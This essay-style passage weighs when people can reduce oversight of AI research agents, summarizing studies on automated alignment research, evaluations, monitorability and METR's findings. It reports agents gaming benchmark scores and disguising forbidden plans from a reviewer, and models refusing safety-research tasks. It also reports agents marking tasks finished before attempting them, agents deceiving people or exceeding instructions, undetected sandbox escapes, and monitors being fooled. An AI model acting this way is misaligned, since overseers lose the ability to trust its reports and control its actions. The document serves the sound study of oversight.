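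These checks were slow, and the delay harmed other researchers. For more than two years, physicists who couldn't reproduce the work had to consider whether the technique was just very hard, a reasonable possibility given what the sapphire measurements had shown. Managers at Bell Labs heard of problems in autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness. Meanwhile, Weiss reported in Science News, Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos had built a research programme inspired by the findings.

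Reputation and punishment don't deter everyone. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, wondered why anyone would fake a spectacular result that others were sure to test. One possible answer was that the person had little fear of replication because they believed the effect was real and expected to get the credit when someone else confirmed it. Many others who fake data probably escape notice. In surveys that Daniele Fanelli pooled in 2009, almost 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated or falsified data at least once, and about 14% said they had seen a colleague do it.

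When a supervisor steps back, more of the checking happens after publication, when it depends on someone else caring about the result. Schön's claims drew so much scrutiny because they were sensational. A false result that is modest and plausible may stand for years because nobody has a reason to repeat the experiment.

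## Which kinds of judgment does an agent need before humans can withdraw oversight?

A hospital may let a trainee do one task alone and still watch another, as ten Cate's levels of entrustment allow, and people could treat research agents the same way. An agent doesn't have to be good at every part of research judgment before its supervisors stop checking some of them. How good it has to be at any one part depends on what a mistake costs, whether anyone will notice it, and whether they can undo it. A rough formula for letting an agent make a decision alone is:

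expected loss = P(mistake) × P(nobody catches it in time) × cost

Kanke's agents were poor at ranking their own experiments, but each experiment cost only about three to five dollars. If half of them were worthless, the loss would average about two dollars per experiment. If an agent misses a fatal flaw in one study in a hundred, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those flaws, one study in a thousand is wrong without anyone knowing. Most journals would probably accept that rate, but it may be far too high for a study used to justify releasing a dangerous system.

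### What a mistake costs

Choosing a poor problem mostly wastes time and money, and researchers can switch to a better one once they notice the mistake. But it is hard to notice, because nobody sees what a study would have found if it was never done. If agents set a safety team's agenda and favour questions that already have a benchmark, the team may never study a danger that has none. The team could start that work later, but the harm might happen first. An agent that only suggests and screens projects can do much less damage, so its low score on TASTE matters less.

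Designing the next experiment is the easiest of the five parts for people to hand over, since the best models match experts when a reliable score is available. A bad experiment on a computer usually wastes only hours, but one in a laboratory or clinic can use up irreplaceable samples or injure someone. A person should therefore still approve any experiment that can't be repeated or reversed.

Accepting too little evidence and failing to recognise suspicious results both lead to false findings that other people build on, as Arthur Ramirez did with Schön's. The second failure is harder for an outsider to catch. A reader can often see from the paper that a sample was too small, but the paper may not show that a rewritten program received zeros instead of rewards. Unless the agent noticed that problem and wrote it down, someone has to examine the code and data to find it.

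An agent can stop too late or too early. Stopping too late wastes money, but a spending limit caps the loss. Stopping too early costs less but is harder to notice, because the result looks like an ordinary negative finding. If other researchers had believed the agent that declared its kind of detector impossible, they might have left a good idea alone for years.

| Part of judgment | Harm if the agent lacks it | Available check | Could people reduce supervision now? |
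|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Wasted effort, or a danger that nobody studies | Experts can compare proposals but may not think of the missing ones | Yes for suggesting and screening ideas, no for setting the agenda |
| Designing the next experiment | Wasted computing time, or lost samples and injuries in physical work | A reliable score, and controls that people agree on beforehand | Yes, if experiments are cheap, repeatable and reliably scored |
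| Deciding how much evidence is enough | Others build on a false result | A proof checker in mathematics, thresholds fixed in advance and replication elsewhere | Yes for formal proofs once a person has checked the statement, otherwise no |
| Recognising suspicious results | A false result with no visible flaw | Known limits, a working baseline, a second method, the raw data | Only for faults that a program can test for |
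| Abandoning a failing approach | Overspending, or the loss of a good idea | Spending limits, a minimum time for exploration, a fresh reviewer | Yes for cheap projects, if nobody treats a negative result as final |

No study has tested these arrangements together, so the last column is a judgment based on how agents performed at each part separately. It also assumes the agent is honest.

### When the false result is about safety

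The most dangerous mistake is a false result that people use as evidence that an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under the plan, each generation of agents helps establish that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research each time. The result is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

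Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. It depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically judge badly. One is inferring from an honesty test how a much more capable system will behave in use. Another is combining many studies whose errors may be related.

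Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that is three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe are:

3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and that the tests would reassure people regardless. The odds then fall to:

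1 / (0.9 × 3⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 10 to 1

That leaves about a 9% chance that the model is scheming, even though no individual paper contains a mistake. An eleventh paper built on the same theory would hardly change that estimate, but one study that didn't need the theory could change it a lot.

Science usually corrects such errors through further work. Physicists believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company may not get this chance. If it trusts a mistaken safety assessment, it may release the system and learn of the error from the harm that follows.

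They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may also be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

This argument isn't based on measurements, and much of it also applies to human researchers, who share assumptions and misjudge what their tests mean too. Nobody has shown that agents' safety assessments would contain more hidden errors than those of researchers working to the same deadline. But the case for keeping people involved doesn't depend on that comparison, because an error rate that is tolerable elsewhere may be too high for safety assessments, whether agents or people make them.

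### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one was a small attempt at such research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system they can't fully evaluate. The weak model provides example answers, and the strong model trains on them. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

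PGR = (score after weak teaching − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could reach 80, and the strong model scores 75 after the weak one teaches it, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97. The agents used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, so the result is much stronger evidence of how much research a laboratory can buy than of whether an agent is better than a person hour for hour.

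Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did badly, whereas those without one designed tests that used few resources before committing to more demanding ones.

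The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In a coding task, the strong model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the answer. Both tricks could raise the score without revealing anything about weak supervision. The researchers caught and disqualified them, but an automated check based only on the score would have counted them as progress.

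The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of task they hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there, using a simple score, so the result isn't strong evidence that the agents' methods can't transfer, but it is a good reason not to judge a method by the 0.97 alone.

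Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, in which case the hard part of alignment research would be evaluating results rather than thinking of ideas. This is plausible if the score used to judge the experiments measures the right thing, but if the score is flawed, running more experiments also gives the agents more chances to find the flaw.

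### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test with stronger safeguards. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks.

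The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. An agent that closes 80% of one gap and 5% of another gets √(0.80 × 0.05), or 0.20, while an ordinary average would give it 0.425. Agents therefore gained little by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied a stronger model, or didn't match their descriptions. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements were real.

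The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on larger models. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced.

The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to devise methods, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. For deception, Anthropic reports that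 the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over human proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

More important for oversight, 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Once people have defined the problem and built a good way to score results, their advice on what to try next may add little. The agents still relied on human ideas, because every run began with a literature review, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique.

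A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

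A mentor might also question the claim that the fixes preserved general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a model's score on one of three ability tests fell by more than the statistical uncertainty, generally 11 to 13 percentage points. They acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be chance, but if the training had no effect, ten independent scores would all fall only about once in a thousand times. The scores aren't fully independent, since some of the models share the same original model, but the pattern looks like a real decline.

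The paper acknowledges other limits. The benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark for an agent to improve on. Some failures may appear only during days of work, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. An agent that tried harder to cheat might also evade the monitor.

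In an early trial on a production model, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents were trying to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit that was used to measure their success, whereas in the main study that audit was a separate test.

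### Why good work doesn't show that an agent is honest

Mentors usually assume that a student is honest and shares their goals. Schön's colleagues did, and his competence gave them no reason to doubt it. A capable agent with a hidden aim would do good work whenever it expected someone to check, as an honest one would. Good work is therefore about equally likely from either agent and doesn't help a supervisor tell them apart. Greater ability makes the problem worse if it also helps the agent work out when someone is checking.

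The alternative is to give agents an opportunity to cheat and see whether they take it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the user and the computer system. The tasks involved monitoring or changing an AI model's behaviour, such as making it less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes the model to be changed was the assistant itself. An assistant could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

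The researchers found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and decided that all of them were false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes because they thought a model was right to protect itself or to report wrongdoing. They also refused in the researchers' own work, when one researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher explained why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

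An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, because the supervisor knows about the disagreement and can do the work another way. But it shows that a model can have views about which safety research should happen. Supervisors also need to know how refusals appear in their records. When the two models worked without a user, they often marked tasks as finished before attempting them, which would have misled anyone who only counted finished tasks.

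The lack of sabotage is reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests. Souly and colleagues made their simulation realistic enough that models could hardly tell its ordinary coding tasks from real ones. But the models could often recognise the sabotage scenarios, partly because the stakes were so high. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A model might also sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will find out, and that confidence is hard to reproduce in a test of this kind.

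Even a test that an agent can't detect could miss rare sabotage. If 300 independent trials turn up none, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent given 100,000 tasks would sabotage about 1,000 of them. Companies therefore also have to monitor agents while they work.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of that monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating in August because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tended to reveal such attempts. Anthropic warned that this might not be true of future models.

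By December 2026 there was evidence that AI models were becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's tests of whether a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that alignment "is not solved", which makes oversight more important as it becomes harder.

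ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

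In another test, models had to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore happened in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a version with its safeguards off and told it to escape, so the results measure ability, not how often a model would try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

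OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, which suggests that the trend will continue. The better a model is at predicting text after its initial training, the more it can work out without writing out its reasoning. Later training can also give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

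This makes it harder to tell an honest omission in research from a deliberate one. GPT-5.6 Sol's log contained the repeated runs that its write-up left out. If a model could plan the same selection without writing down its reasons, the runs would still be in the log, but a supervisor would have to infer why they were there. Supervisors should therefore rely more on code, data and independent reruns, which remain useful even when the reasoning can't be read.

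### What companies already delegate

AI companies haven't waited for answers to these questions. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. Meyers points out in *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* that none of the companies could veto the conclusions.

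According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work. They completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at challenges that needed strategic judgment. This division is close to the one in the table, although companies may have reached it because it was profitable rather than because it was safe.

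On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. But it judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

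METR also tested how well Anthropic could monitor its agents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because those models needed to write out their reasoning to do difficult work. AISI's December results weaken that conclusion for newer models.

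People often no longer monitor agents themselves. monika_j and Hobbhahn wrote in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (November 2026) that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, had become the main oversight of agents inside the companies. They want independent evaluators to work inside each developer and test whether its monitors would notice an agent trying to evade them. That would also help with a weakness of the August study, which used the same model to do the research and to look for cheating.

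### Measuring the gap

Whether a company has withdrawn too much supervision is partly a matter of counting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They want to track the difference between what a company needs and what it has:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

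Research agents leave detailed logs and can help with checking, which makes oversight easier. But they also produce more work to check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes. The time agents save may also go into building more capable systems instead of reviewing the agents' work.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. A company could list which actions its agents may take without human approval, record how researchers divide their time, and ask how far AI influenced major decisions such as starting a large training run. It could also instruct an agent to sabotage an experiment in a controlled setting and see whether the company's ordinary checks catch the sabotage. A permission list resembles a hospital's record of what each trainee may do alone, but it shows only what the company allows, not whether the agents deserve that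 permission.

The most useful measure for that purpose would be the share of agents' work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. If companies review the riskiest work most closely, reviewed work may contain more defects than unreviewed work even when the review is effective. They could avoid this by choosing at random which low-risk outputs get a full review. A defect counts only if someone finds it, which may take years for a research result. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it is worst for the two parts of judgment where agents most need supervision.

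### How much to hand over

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research despite the risks. He says the effort has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways. AI systems may improve too fast for human researchers to solve the alignment problem in time, so he wants AI that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts. He recommends concentrating first on empirical work, where experiments provide feedback, and then using that progress to help with conceptual questions, which are harder to check.

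The August results support that order, since agents made rapid progress once they had benchmarks, but they don't show that the next step will work. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even an empirical study needs someone to decide what its results imply for a more capable system. Companies can also measure improvements in capabilities more easily than improvements in alignment, and can usually recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities. Agents might therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems more than they speed up safety research. But if companies automate capabilities research anyway, keeping safety research entirely human would widen that gap.

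Others expect models to develop good judgment with more training. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the idea that practice on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones, citing an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is more plausible than a year ago. The newest models choose experiments at least as well as experts on some tasks, and two of them coped well with a simulator that left out some of the physics. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that apparent successes on vague tasks, such as writing, mostly involve work that people can judge reliably, so training can reward it directly.

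That reply shows why supervisors need a way to find out whether judgment has carried over, though it doesn't prove that it won't. If nobody can tell good answers from bad ones on the task that matters, a model could acquire the judgment and nobody could confirm it. A company that withdrew supervision at that point might be right, but it would be relying on luck.

Some would keep people in charge however well agents score on benchmarks. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making systems more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinise them. High scores can't answer this objection, because even a very accurate agent can't lose its job or stand trial. If agents replace most researchers, a handful of executives could also end up making decisions that many people used to influence.

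Keeping a person formally in charge achieves little, though, if that person approves work they don't have time to read or can't understand. Wright's mentors were in charge of their trainees, but most never looked at the raw data. People are more likely to have real control if they focus on a few decisions: which dangers to study, what would count as evidence of safety, and whether to release a system. They could then let agents run thousands of cheap experiments unsupervised and use the time saved to examine the evidence behind those decisions.
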